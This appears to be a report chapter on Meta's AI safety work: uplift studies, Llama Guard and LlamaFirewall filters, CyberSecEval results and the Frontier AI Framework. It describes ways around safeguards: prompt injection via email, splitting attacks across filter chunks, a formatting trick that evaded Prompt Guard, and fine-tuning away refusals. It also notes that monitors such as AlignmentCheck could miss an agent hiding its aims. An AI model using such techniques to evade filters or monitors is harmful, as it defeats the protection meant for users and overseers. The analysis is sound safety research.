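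*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tracked violations and false refusals together and added many borderline examples to the training data. Smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data to reach the same standard. Safety training in English did not carry over well to other languages, so Meta collected separate data for each one. Its testers found that long conversations produced more harmful answers than single questions, because a user could start with something innocent and escalate. Meta reported low violation rates compared with rivals, but it did not name them and used its own private tests. It acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the numbers.

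### Whether Llama 3 helped people plan attacks

Refusal rates do not measure how much damage a model could do if it did not refuse. For Llama 3, published in July 2024, Meta ran two uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model.

One test of Llama 3 concerned chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack, including how they would acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. A control group could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, connected to web search, a tool for running code and a library of several hundred scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan on its accuracy, detail, chances of avoiding detection and likelihood of success.

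Meta found no significant difference between the groups, either overall or for any model size or type of weapon. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

The design was good in several respects, especially the control group with internet access and the tools given to the Llama teams. But Meta did not publish the number of teams. It wrote that a preliminary study had shown the sample to be large enough, but did not say how small an effect the sample could detect, so readers cannot tell whether the study ruled out a 10% improvement or only a doubling. The separate analyses by model and weapon each used fewer teams and could rule out only larger improvements.

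The study also tested planning on paper over a single working day, by people with moderate skills at most, so it could not measure help with laboratory work or over several months. Meta did not state whether the teams used a version of Llama that still refused dangerous requests. If they did, the result would understate how much help an attacker could get from a copy that did not refuse.

Meta published much more about the cyberattack study. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes how researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge with internet access, then an hour on a similarly difficult one with both internet access and the largest Llama 3 model. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

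| Group | Phases completed with Llama | Time per phase with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | about 9 minutes less |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | just under 2 minutes less |

None of the differences in completion was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. That is a fair reading, but the result is compatible with a wide range of effects. If the novices' 22% gain is compatible with no effect, it is about equally compatible with a gain of 44%. With 31 people each tested twice, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain only if that gain is at least about half the typical variation in improvement between people. Wan and colleagues warned that their study could detect only large effects.

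None of the 31 novices finished every phase, even with Llama. With so few people, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%, which would matter for a model that anyone can download.

Everyone worked without Llama in the first hour, so they may have done better with it in the second because of what they had already learned. That would make Llama look more helpful than it was. But some people were short of time in the second hour, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, which would make it look less helpful. Nobody can say which effect was larger. A better design would have randomly assigned half the group to use Llama first. The study is reasonable evidence that Llama 3 did not turn beginners into capable hackers in an hour, but weak evidence about subtler effects.

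### What Meta published about Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and published much less information about their dangerous capabilities. The model card, which Red Hat reproduced with deployment instructions as Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025), lists three critical risks: chemical, biological and other weapons, child safety, and cyberattacks. It omits loss of control, as one would expect if the lab's leaders thought that risk too remote to test for.

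Meta stated that it had used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to test whether Llama 4 could help attackers with chemical or biological weapons, but it did not give the result. For cyberattacks, it concluded that the models posed no risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". It said its staff had identified the abilities a catastrophic attack would require, then tested Llama 4 and similar models for them. The model card contains no scores, pass mark or descriptions of individual tests.

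Meta may well have had good results that it chose not to publish. Withholding results matters more for open weights than for a closed product, because outsiders who later disagreed with Meta's judgment could do nothing about the copies people had already downloaded.

The card contains more about making the model less preachy. Meta put "great emphasis" on reducing refusals of harmless prompts and suggested that developers instruct the model never to lecture people. This was a sensible aim, since Llama 2 had refused a harmless question about Christmas crack, a candy. It also shows what Meta was focused on in early 2025, before Wang arrived.

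### Why open weights change the problem

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups showed that a small amount of further training could make a Llama chat model answer most of the requests that Meta had trained it to refuse. The altered models kept most of their general ability. The further training cost a tiny fraction of what it cost to build the model, and one person could easily afford it.

Meta's account of Llama 2 helps explain why safety training is so easy to undo. The base model had already learned from unfiltered text, and safety training mostly changed which answers it gave, leaving its knowledge in place. A few thousand examples were enough to start changing how the model responded, so it is not surprising that a modest amount of further training can undo its refusals. Many people have innocent reasons to do this, such as building a tool that detects hate speech or being tired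 of false refusals.

Meta also published the Llama 2 base model, which had not been trained to refuse requests, so people who wanted a model without refusals did not have to remove them. Meta advised developers to use the base model only "after significant safety tuning", but it had no way to make them comply.

*HarmBench* measured how well models resist attacks that search for wording to get past their training, without changing the weights. That robustness is of limited use against a determined attacker who can change the weights, which is easier than finding such wording. Separate filters such as Llama Guard are also of limited use, since anyone running a private copy of the model can leave the filter out.

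Safety training still does some good in an open model. Most people use a model with little or no modification, and the training protects them from disturbing answers and makes casual misuse less convenient. Meta described the main purpose of Llama 4's safety training as giving developers a safe model that needs less work before they can use it. That goal is reasonable, but achieving it falls far short of preventing terrorists from misusing the model.

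A test before release measures what people can do with a model at the time, but attackers can keep improving their methods after publication. Wan and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3 could carry out a ransomware attack on its own. In 85 runs it found open ports and network services but never exploited a weakness. The researchers had not tried further training or more elaborate software around the model, and noted that skilled attackers might do better with them. They cited work at Google in which such software significantly improved a model's ability to find security flaws.

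### Meta's case for publishing anyway

If refusals are easy to remove, a company that publishes weights needs evidence that even a model that never refused would add little danger. Meta's main argument concerned marginal risk, meaning the extra harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. By this measure, a model that can recite a textbook adds little risk if the textbook is already widely available. This is why both Llama 3 studies compared the model with the internet.

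Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the result depends heavily on the comparison. Wan and colleagues tested how well models could persuade a simulated victim to open a malicious file. Human graders gave Llama 3 an average of 2.62 out of 5 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90, and the researchers concluded that Llama was unlikely to add to the risk from models already available. However, OpenAI could monitor its own service for fraud and close accounts, so a slightly weaker model that nobody monitors may be more useful to a criminal. The researchers recommended that cloud companies hosting Llama monitor its use and filter requests, which helps only when the criminal rents the model from a company that does this.

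The comparison with other open models has a different flaw. Each model Meta publishes becomes part of the baseline for the next release, by Meta or anyone else. If each of ten releases raised the number of successful attacks by 5%, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would raise the number by 63%. A lab could avoid this by also measuring danger against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before language models existed. The Llama 3 studies came close to that by including groups that had only the internet, and comparisons with those groups are more informative than comparisons with rival models.

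Meta also argued that openness improves safety because many people can examine a model. In *Llama 2* it wrote that collaboration "will make these models better and safer", much as LeCun told the Senate that year. Outsiders did test Llama 2 far more thoroughly than they could have tested a model behind an interface, and their methods helped the whole field. But the analogy with open-source software fails for repairs. The owner of a web server fixes a security flaw because it endangers the owner. A person who uses Llama for fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses to help, so scrutiny improves the next model but not the one already released.

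The remaining argument is that open models help defenders. Wan and colleagues pointed out that an AI able to find software flaws could help people fix them first. The argument is most convincing in computer security, where defenders can test their own systems before an attacker does. Zuckerberg's point that large organizations have more computing power also has some force there. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update. And if Llama 3 gave hackers no significant help, it probably gave defenders little help with the same tasks. Both the benefits and the dangers grow as models improve, so Meta's evidence from 2024 cannot settle the question for later models.

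On balance, Meta's case for publishing the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 was fairly good. The models were weak by today's standards, and nothing in the studies suggests that they gave attackers a large advantage. But the case depended on the models being weak, and Meta published less evidence for Llama 4 than for the less capable models before it.

### Closed release and the partial return to open weights

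Meta changed course in April 2026 and kept the weights of the first Muse Spark private (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Keeping weights private lets a company monitor use, add filters that users cannot remove, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

A company that keeps its weights private can release a model in stages. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, it held back the setting that lets the model reason for longest until it had finished more safety tests, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). A company cannot hold back such a setting with open weights, because users decide how long to run the model.

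Safety was probably not the only reason for the change. Keeping a strong model private also stops competitors from building on it, and Meta had begun offering its models to developers through its own interface. Constantin reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3. Publishing the weights would not exempt a model this powerful from all of the EU's rules, because the open-source exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

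Meta carried out the plan for version 1.2 on October 15, releasing the model as Muse Spark Open. It had already published the much smaller Muse Glimmer in August. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertised that it could run on two Apple desktop computers. Someone with that equipment can run the model without a cloud company, so the monitoring that Wan and colleagues recommended in 2024 would not cover them.

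Meta acknowledged that open weights carry their own risks and gave Muse Spark 1.2 additional safety training for that reason. It reported strong safeguards and said the model met its risk framework's thresholds for release. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for training the model further. Developers need such tools to adapt a model to their own work, but the tools can also be used to remove the additional safety training as easily as the rest, unless Meta has found a way to make it last, and it has not announced one.

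The release improved on Llama's in one way, because Meta first offered version 1.2 through its own services and had a chance to see how people tried to misuse it. Meta would learn less from this about what people do once they can remove the model's refusals. At launch, Meta published detailed test results in the model card but promised the full evaluation report only "soon". A company could still act on problems that readers found in a late report on a closed model, but people could download the weights of Muse Spark Open before they could read the full evidence that publishing them was safe.

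Meta launched its strongest model, Muse Wonder, a few days before Muse Spark Open but kept it proprietary, and Wang cited security and performance as reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the October release as a conditional reversal. This seems right, since Meta now publishes some capable models but holds back its best one. Holding back the best model reduces the marginal risk of each release if others already offer something similar. Meta claims only to have the most capable *US* open-weight model, so foreign ones may be stronger. But Meta has not committed to a fixed delay before publishing weights, or to a level of ability above which it will never publish them, so it could publish Muse Wonder's weights once it has a better model.

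## Llama Guard and the Purple Llama tools

Developers who build on an open model can add filters around it to supplement its safety training. Meta began publishing tools for this under the name Purple Llama on December 7, 2023, weeks after it broke up its Responsible AI team.

Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) traces the project's name to "purple teaming", a computer security practice that combines the work of a red team, which attacks a system, and a blue team, which defends it. Purple Llama started with two tools. CyberSecEval tests how often a model writes insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. Llama Guard is a classifier that labels prompts and answers so that a product can block the unsafe ones.

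Meta intended the tools for outside developers and wanted to "level the playing field" among them. It allowed both research and commercial use. It named Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, NVIDIA and many others as partners.

Prompt injection is an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads, for example by hiding them in a web page or an email. Willison (2023), the programmer who coined the term, was disappointed to find only one mention of it in the release, in a 27-page guide for developers. He wrote that the guide described it incorrectly. Meta did much to fill this gap over the next sixteen months.

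### How Llama Guard judges a conversation

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they built the classifier from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, to keep it cheap to run. Each time it runs, it receives a text with four parts:

- a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's
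- the conversation
- the format for the verdict

Llama Guard then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes for the categories the conversation violates. The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and other criminal planning.

The Llama Guard paper uses an example to show why the user's message and the AI's reply should be judged separately. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The reply counts as criminal planning even though the question is safe. According to Inan and colleagues, none of the existing moderation tools distinguished between the user and the AI in this way.

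A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the probability that the verdict starts with "unsafe" can serve as a score:

*s* = P(first token is "unsafe", given the categories and the conversation)

The developer picks a cut-off *t*, and the product blocks the message if *s* is at least *t*. The choice of *t* depends on which mistakes the developer would rather make. Suppose a homework helper receives 10,000 prompts a day, 100 of them harmful. With invented numbers, three cut-offs might work out like this:

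| Cut-off | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches, and precision is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful. At a cut-off of 0.5, recall is 85% and precision is 46%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises recall to 95%, but precision falls to 19%, because the filter catches 10 more harmful prompts and blocks 300 more harmless ones. The lower cut-off is worthwhile only if missing one harmful prompt is at least 30 times as bad as refusing one harmless prompt. Missing one might be that bad when a child asks about suicide, but probably not when someone asks for a copy of song lyrics.

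### Changing the rules without retraining

Developers can edit Llama Guard's category list because Inan and colleagues trained the model to follow whatever list it received. A site for hunters, for example, could drop the weapons category and keep the rest. In some training examples, the researchers removed random categories that the conversation did not violate. In others, they removed every category that the conversation did violate and changed the correct verdict to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so the model could not memorize that category 3 meant crime.

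The researchers tested Llama Guard's ability to use different categories on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labeled under its own rules. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when the researchers added descriptions and a few examples of each category. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856. The gains are small, but the developer only has to write a longer prompt to get them.

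Developers can retrain Llama Guard to follow new rules with relatively few examples. After training on a fifth of the examples in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and AI, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of them.

### The training data and first results

Llama Guard's training data started with prompts from a harmlessness dataset that Anthropic had published. Meta's Llama models generated answers to them, some helpful and some refusals, and Meta's red team labeled both the prompts and the answers. Meta trained Llama Guard on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs and kept the rest for testing.

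This dataset is small and uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard caught 88.5% of the self-harm prompts in the test, but that figure comes from only about two dozen examples.

The researchers compared classifiers without choosing a single cut-off. They plotted precision against recall at every cut-off and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

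| Classifier | Meta's prompts | Meta's answers | OpenAI's prompts | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective, a filter for online comments | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard had an advantage on Meta's own data because it was trained to apply the same rules as Meta's labelers. Perspective, for instance, has no category for illegal weapons. OpenAI's tool had a similar advantage on OpenAI's prompts. ToxicChat is the fairest comparison because none of the three classifiers had trained on it. Llama Guard did best there, but its score was far from perfect.

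At a cut-off of 0.5, Llama Guard caught 86% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's test, and 88% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model not specially trained for the task, caught 95%, but only 72% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe.

These precision figures would fall sharply in a real product. Almost half the prompts in Meta's data were unsafe, which implies that Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe ones. If only 1% of a product's prompts were unsafe, Llama Guard would block about 13 harmless prompts for each harmful one at the same error rates. The real ratio would probably be better, since Anthropic's prompts came from people trying to provoke a model, and ordinary questions are easier to recognize as safe. Still, a developer who read only the headline scores could underestimate how many users would complain.

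### Later versions, to Llama Guard 4

Meta updated Llama Guard with each generation of Llama. The third generation, in 2024, adopted a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* could moderate text in eight languages. A version with 1 billion parameters took less computing power to run, and another could judge images. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, the company created training data by using known tricks to get harmful answers from other models. People labeled some of these answers and the largest Llama 3.1 model labeled the rest, so the classifier may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

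Llama Guard 4 came out in April 2025 and handles text and images in one model with 12 billion parameters. It has 14 categories, including child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, privacy, defamation, false information about voting procedures, and attempts to abuse the tools that let a model run code. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* gives results from a private test in which the classifier judged a model's answers:

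| Material | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Change in harmful answers caught since Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | +4 points |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | −2 points |
| Prompts with one image | 41% | 9% | +10 points |
| Prompts with several images | 61% | 9% | +20 points |

Llama Guard 4 missed almost a third of harmful answers in English and more than half in other languages. The first version caught 87% of harmful answers, but on a different test with different categories, so the two results do not show that the classifier got worse. Part of the 20-point gain on several images comes from Meta's comparison method, because the older model could process only the last image.

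The low figure for other languages may partly reflect the cut-off for flagging an answer. The classifier wrongly flagged only 3% of safe answers in those languages, compared with 11% in English, so a developer could lower the cut-off for them and catch more harmful answers without wrongly flagging too many safe ones. Developers would have to know to do this, and many probably use the default.

A filter with these error rates can still be useful behind a well-trained model. If a model gave harmful answers to 2% of hostile prompts and the filter caught 69% of those answers, only about 0.6% of the prompts would lead to harm. But this assumes that the filter is no worse at judging the harmful answers that the model's training failed to prevent than at judging others. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of the models it was meant to protect, so the two probably share some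 blind spots.

Developers can also choose where to put the filter. Checking prompts can block harmful requests before the model answers. In some of Meta's tests, this prevented more violations than checking answers did, but it also led to more refusals. Checking answers instead lets the model respond well to a dangerous question, for example by directing a suicidal user to a helpline.

Meta left comparisons with competitors out of the Llama Guard 4 results because other classifiers follow different rules. That is reasonable, since different rules had also made the 2023 comparison hard to interpret. But the omission leaves developers without a shared measure for comparing classifiers, and they cannot rerun Meta's private test. Meta also warned that the classifier might do poorly on defamation, copyright and elections, where judging content can require up-to-date facts, and that attackers might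 find ways around it.

### CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval measures the problems that filters are supposed to reduce. For the first version, described in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) wrote 189 rules that detect 50 kinds of insecure coding in eight programming languages. They used the rules to find insecure passages in public code. They then gave a model either the ten lines before each passage or a description of what the code did, and checked whether the model repeated the mistake.

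The detection rules flagged 30% of the code suggestions from seven Meta and OpenAI models as insecure. The true rate was probably higher, because a manual check found that the rules caught only 79% of insecure code, while 96% of what they flagged was insecure. Correcting for both errors gives about 36%. Models that were better at programming tended to suggest insecure code more often, perhaps because they had also learned people's bad habits.

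The other half of the benchmark had 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and a second model judged whether each answer would be useful to an attacker. On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests. But many of the requests resemble ordinary security work, such as scanning a network for weaknesses, and in some the user is identified as a security tester. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 such test sets, notes that the release gives no measure of how well different raters agree. Without one, it is hard to tell how many of the 53% were real failures.

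Meta addressed part of this problem in the next version, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which added requests that sound malicious but are harmless and measured how often models refused them. Many models could answer most of these and still refuse most malicious requests. The new version also tested prompt injection, which Willison had found missing at the launch. Between 26% and 41% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. Models also complied with 13% to 47% of requests to attack the system that ran their code.

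The third version accompanied Llama 3 in July 2024 and included the studies of hacking and phishing by Wan and colleagues. On the older tests, the models still wrote insecure code 31% of the time when completing a program. Prompt injections succeeded against the largest Llama 3 model 22% of the time. Wan and colleagues used these results to argue for Meta's filters, which they published alongside the model.

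One of the filters, Code Shield, scans the code a model writes for insecure patterns before anyone runs it. Its rules are similar to the ones CyberSecEval uses to grade models' answers, so a good score for Code Shield on this benchmark would be little evidence that the code it passes is free of mistakes that both sets of rules overlook.

These tests mostly used single prompts, whereas a real attacker would persist and disguise the request. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues more broadly that risk depends not only on a model's abilities but also on whether criminals would adopt it and how much damage they could then do. In the paper's tests, leading models complied with most requests for help with cyberattacks, but their answers were only moderately accurate, and the paper rated the overall risk as moderate. The 53% figure may therefore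 overstate the danger, because a wrong answer can waste an attacker's time. But models' accuracy has improved since early 2025, so a high rate of compliance matters more now.

CyberSecEval 4, released in April 2025, focused on defense. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) describes two benchmarks. One, developed with the security company CrowdStrike, covers the work of security analysts, and the other covers fixing flaws before attackers can use them. These benchmarks could provide evidence for Meta's earlier argument that open models help defenders, but they are less useful for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

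### Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall

Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024 to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to override a model's safety training. It looks for signs of an attack in a message, whereas Llama Guard looks at the message's subject. Outside security researchers soon showed that a trivial formatting change could get most attacks past the first version.

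Meta released a new version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, in April 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both less than a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 4. Both models label text "benign" or "malicious". They can read only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so developers have to split longer documents and check each piece. An attacker might exploit this by spreading an instruction across several harmless-looking pieces.

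Meta combined its security filters in LlamaFirewall, which it released the same day for people building AI agents. Agents are a tempting target for prompt injection because they read untrusted text and can then act on it. An assistant that reads a person's email, for example, might find a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. According to Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, the system has three main parts:

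- Prompt Guard 2 scans the text that reaches the agent.
- AlignmentCheck uses a language model to read the agent's reasoning and look for signs that it has stopped pursuing the user's goal.
- CodeShield, the scanner from 2024, checks any code the agent writes.

Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in which attackers try to hijack an agent. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reported that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without protection, 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck, and 1.75% with both. If the two filters had missed attacks independently, the combined rate would have been about 1.2%, so the overlap in what they missed was fairly small. The agent's success rate on its real tasks fell to 42.7%, which The Daily Pac described as a modest drop.

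Cutting successful attacks by 90% is a good result for a filter that developers can add to an existing agent. The result may not hold up against a determined attacker, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and anyone can download LlamaFirewall and practice against it. Even without practice, an attacker who tried 100 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once if every attempt had a separate 1.75% chance of success.

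AlignmentCheck is also relevant to loss of control, a danger that a lab led by skeptics would be expected to neglect. It is designed to detect when an agent has drifted from its user's goal, so it might catch an agent that did so without any outside attacker. Chennabasappa and colleagues, who did this work before Wang arrived, listed "agent misalignment" among the risks they wanted to reduce. But Meta called AlignmentCheck experimental and tested it mainly against hijacking. It also depends on the agent's written reasoning being honest, which is a safer assumption for an agent fooled by an attacker than for one hiding its aims.

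Mozilla.ai, a company Mozilla founded, argued in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* that most guardrail models check only an agent's inputs and outputs, not what happens inside it. Llama Guard has this weakness. AlignmentCheck was an early attempt to fix it.

### Whom the filters protect

Wan and colleagues separated risks to the people who run or use a product from risks to everyone else, and filters are much better suited to the first kind. A bank has good reasons to install a filter, since it does not want its chatbot to be hijacked by strangers or to upset customers. But if a criminal uses Llama to write phishing messages, the victims are outsiders, and the criminal decides whether the filter runs.

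Even honest developers may decide against a filter. Llama Guard 4 is a second model that has to run for every message it checks, so checking both the prompt and the answer means running it twice. It also blocks some harmless requests, which annoys customers. Meta's *Llama Protections* advises developers to filter all of a model's inputs and outputs, and warns that no single tool prevents all risks. The Llama 4 license required users to obey the law and Meta's acceptable use policy, but not to run a filter. A stricter license might have persuaded some careless companies to run one, though it would hardly have stopped criminals.

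LeCun had compared AI safeguards to the brakes that manufacturers fit to cars, but Meta offered its safeguards as separate, free tools and left customers to install them. This was still better than publishing a model alone. Because the tools were open, a hospital could filter conversations without sending them to another company, and researchers could look for flaws in the filter. But attackers could also study it without the risk that a provider would notice and close their accounts.

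Llama Guard's harm categories cover crime, abuse, privacy and bad advice, but not AI systems that deceive or resist their operators. This is what one would expect from skeptics of AI risk, but it is weak evidence about Meta's leaders. OpenAI's moderation tool covered hate, harassment, self-harm, sex and violence, and few people would conclude from this that OpenAI's leaders dismissed the danger of losing control of AI.

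### Use of the tools and their upkeep

Developers can get Llama Guard from several large providers. Microsoft offers version 3 on Azure, and NVIDIA offers version 4 as a trial service under the name *llama-guard-4-12b*. Chennabasappa and colleagues wrote that Meta runs LlamaFirewall in its own products, and that use is better evidence of confidence in the tool than a list of partners. The lead developer told Help Net Security that LlamaFirewall works with "any AI system, open or closed", as long as the system lets developers add security features.

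Usage figures for Llama Guard are modest. The model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 76,428 downloads of Llama Guard 4 in one month, a pace of about 900,000 a year. People had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times before Purple Llama launched. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because a company can download a filter once and run it on millions of conversations. But Meta's *llama-guard-4-12b* page on the hosting service Replicate shows only 76,900 runs in total. A chatbot that checked 10,000 messages a day would reach that number in about eight days. Nobody seems to know what share of products built on Llama use any filter, and that share matters more for safety than the number of downloads.

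Interest among programmers was also moderate. By early 2025, about 2,900 people had bookmarked the Purple Llama code and 32 had contributed to it, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. The newest classifier, version 4, has been harder for some developers to adopt. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, the documentation for a toolkit that runs many filters, covers version 3 but omits version 4 because of the software that version needs to process images.

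Meta still offers the tools but seems to have slowed their development. It published four generations of Llama Guard between December 2023 and April 2025. In August 2026, its developer site listed the new Muse models, but the current versions of the tools were still Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2. The site still described Prompt Guard 2 as a tool for Llama 3 and Llama 4. The most recent sign of activity is a September 2025 research paper on the security analyst benchmark.

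The slowdown makes sense for the period of closed release, when outside developers had no new Meta model to protect. That changed with Muse Glimmer, which Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* strongly recommends that developers add guardrails but does not name any. It also reports that 28.4% of prompt injection attacks succeeded against the model in a test called Siren AgentDojo, so developers who build agents on it still need protection. Meta did not mention a filter when it announced the much more powerful Muse Spark Open in October.

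Developers can still use the older filters with the new models, since Llama Guard can check text from any source, but the filters are becoming less suited to them. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on data from more than 100 languages, while the company's results for Llama Guard 4 cover only eight. In seven of those eight, the filter missed more than half of the harmful answers.

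## The Frontier AI Framework and its 2026 revision

Llama Guard and the other filters deal mostly with everyday harms. For threats on the scale of a biological attack, Meta has a written policy on when a model is too dangerous to build or release. It published the first version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, on February 3, 2025, and replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 7, 2026.

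### The Seoul pledge

In May 2024, at an international summit on AI in Seoul, Meta and fifteen other companies agreed to publish such a policy, explaining how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do about those risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a policy by March 2025.

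Several of them, including Meta, published in the weeks around the next summit, in Paris, which was the deadline. Meta also defended open models in its announcement, writing, "Open sourcing AI is not optional" (preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Meta Approach to Frontier AI*). Yet Meta accepted in the policy that some models might be too dangerous to release. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, called this a "refreshing concession" in its commentary *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, but pointed out that Meta had already committed itself in Seoul.

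### How version 1 worked

Meta (2025) began by listing six catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. For each one, it described threat scenarios (ways that particular kinds of people might cause the outcome) and then the abilities a model would need to help them.

| Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenario |
|---|---|
| Automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | AI carries out the whole attack for much less than criminals charge |
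| Automated use of serious software flaws before defenders can fix them | AI finds flaws that would take an expert team a month or more |
| Widespread economic damage from fraud | AI runs long scams, from winning a victim's trust to moving the money |
| Spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups become able to do complex laboratory work |
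| Spread of high-impact biological weapons, similar to known ones, to highly skilled people | A well-funded group produces such a weapon, or makes a weaker one as dangerous |
| High-impact biological weapons with new abilities | A group with extensive resources develops one much faster |

Meta gave two reasons for starting from outcomes. The first was that models' abilities change quickly, but the disasters worth preventing stay much the same. The second was that this approach let it concentrate on urgent dangers rather than on "theoretical risks from particular capabilities" that its models might never have. The second reason fits LeCun's views, although any company with a limited safety budget might want to concentrate it on urgent dangers.

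Staff then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. Meta defined this as being "an essential controlling factor", so that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. The answer led to one of three ratings:

- **Critical:** the model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta could not reduce the risk enough for the kind of release it planned. Meta would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts.
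- **High:** the model would give significant help with a scenario but would not make it possible. Meta would not release the model, and only a core research team could use it.
- **Moderate:** the model would give no significant help. Meta could release it.

The "stop" and "do not release" rules were not necessarily final. Meta could release a high-risk model if safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. For a critical-risk model, staff would pause development, try out safeguards, and check whether an attacker would still face other barriers. For example, a model might be able to guide someone through making a weapon, while no scenario covered the difficulty of spreading it. Meta would then add a scenario covering that difficulty and rate the model again, and the rating might drop to high. If staff found no such barrier, development would stay on hold until they had adequate safeguards.

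Checking whether a danger is real before abandoning an expensive model is sensible, but the procedure also allowed Meta to rewrite its rules in the middle of a case, just after an unwelcome result.

Version 1 set no numerical pass marks because, Meta wrote, the science of testing was too immature for them. Instead, experts would discuss the evidence and senior staff would make the final decision. For models below the critical risk level, they would also consider the benefits of release, but Meta did not say how much benefit could make up for a given amount of risk.

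### Objections to version 1

The word "uniquely" drew the most criticism. The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still count as critical if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Under Meta's definition it probably would not. Taken literally, the definition means that the second of two equally dangerous models could never be critical, because attackers could use the first.

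In a forum post titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch found a similar loophole in the high rating. Meta compared a model's help with that of existing resources, including "existing AI models", so a model that gave terrorists a great deal of help could get a moderate rating if a rival's model already gave them nearly as much. Comparisons of Llama 3 with other open models had the same weakness.

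Stein-Perlman also thought the bar for cyberattacks was very high. Version 1 counted a break-in only if the victim had installed every software update and followed the best security practices. Many organizations do neither, so an AI that could break into thousands of ordinary hospitals might not have met the bar.

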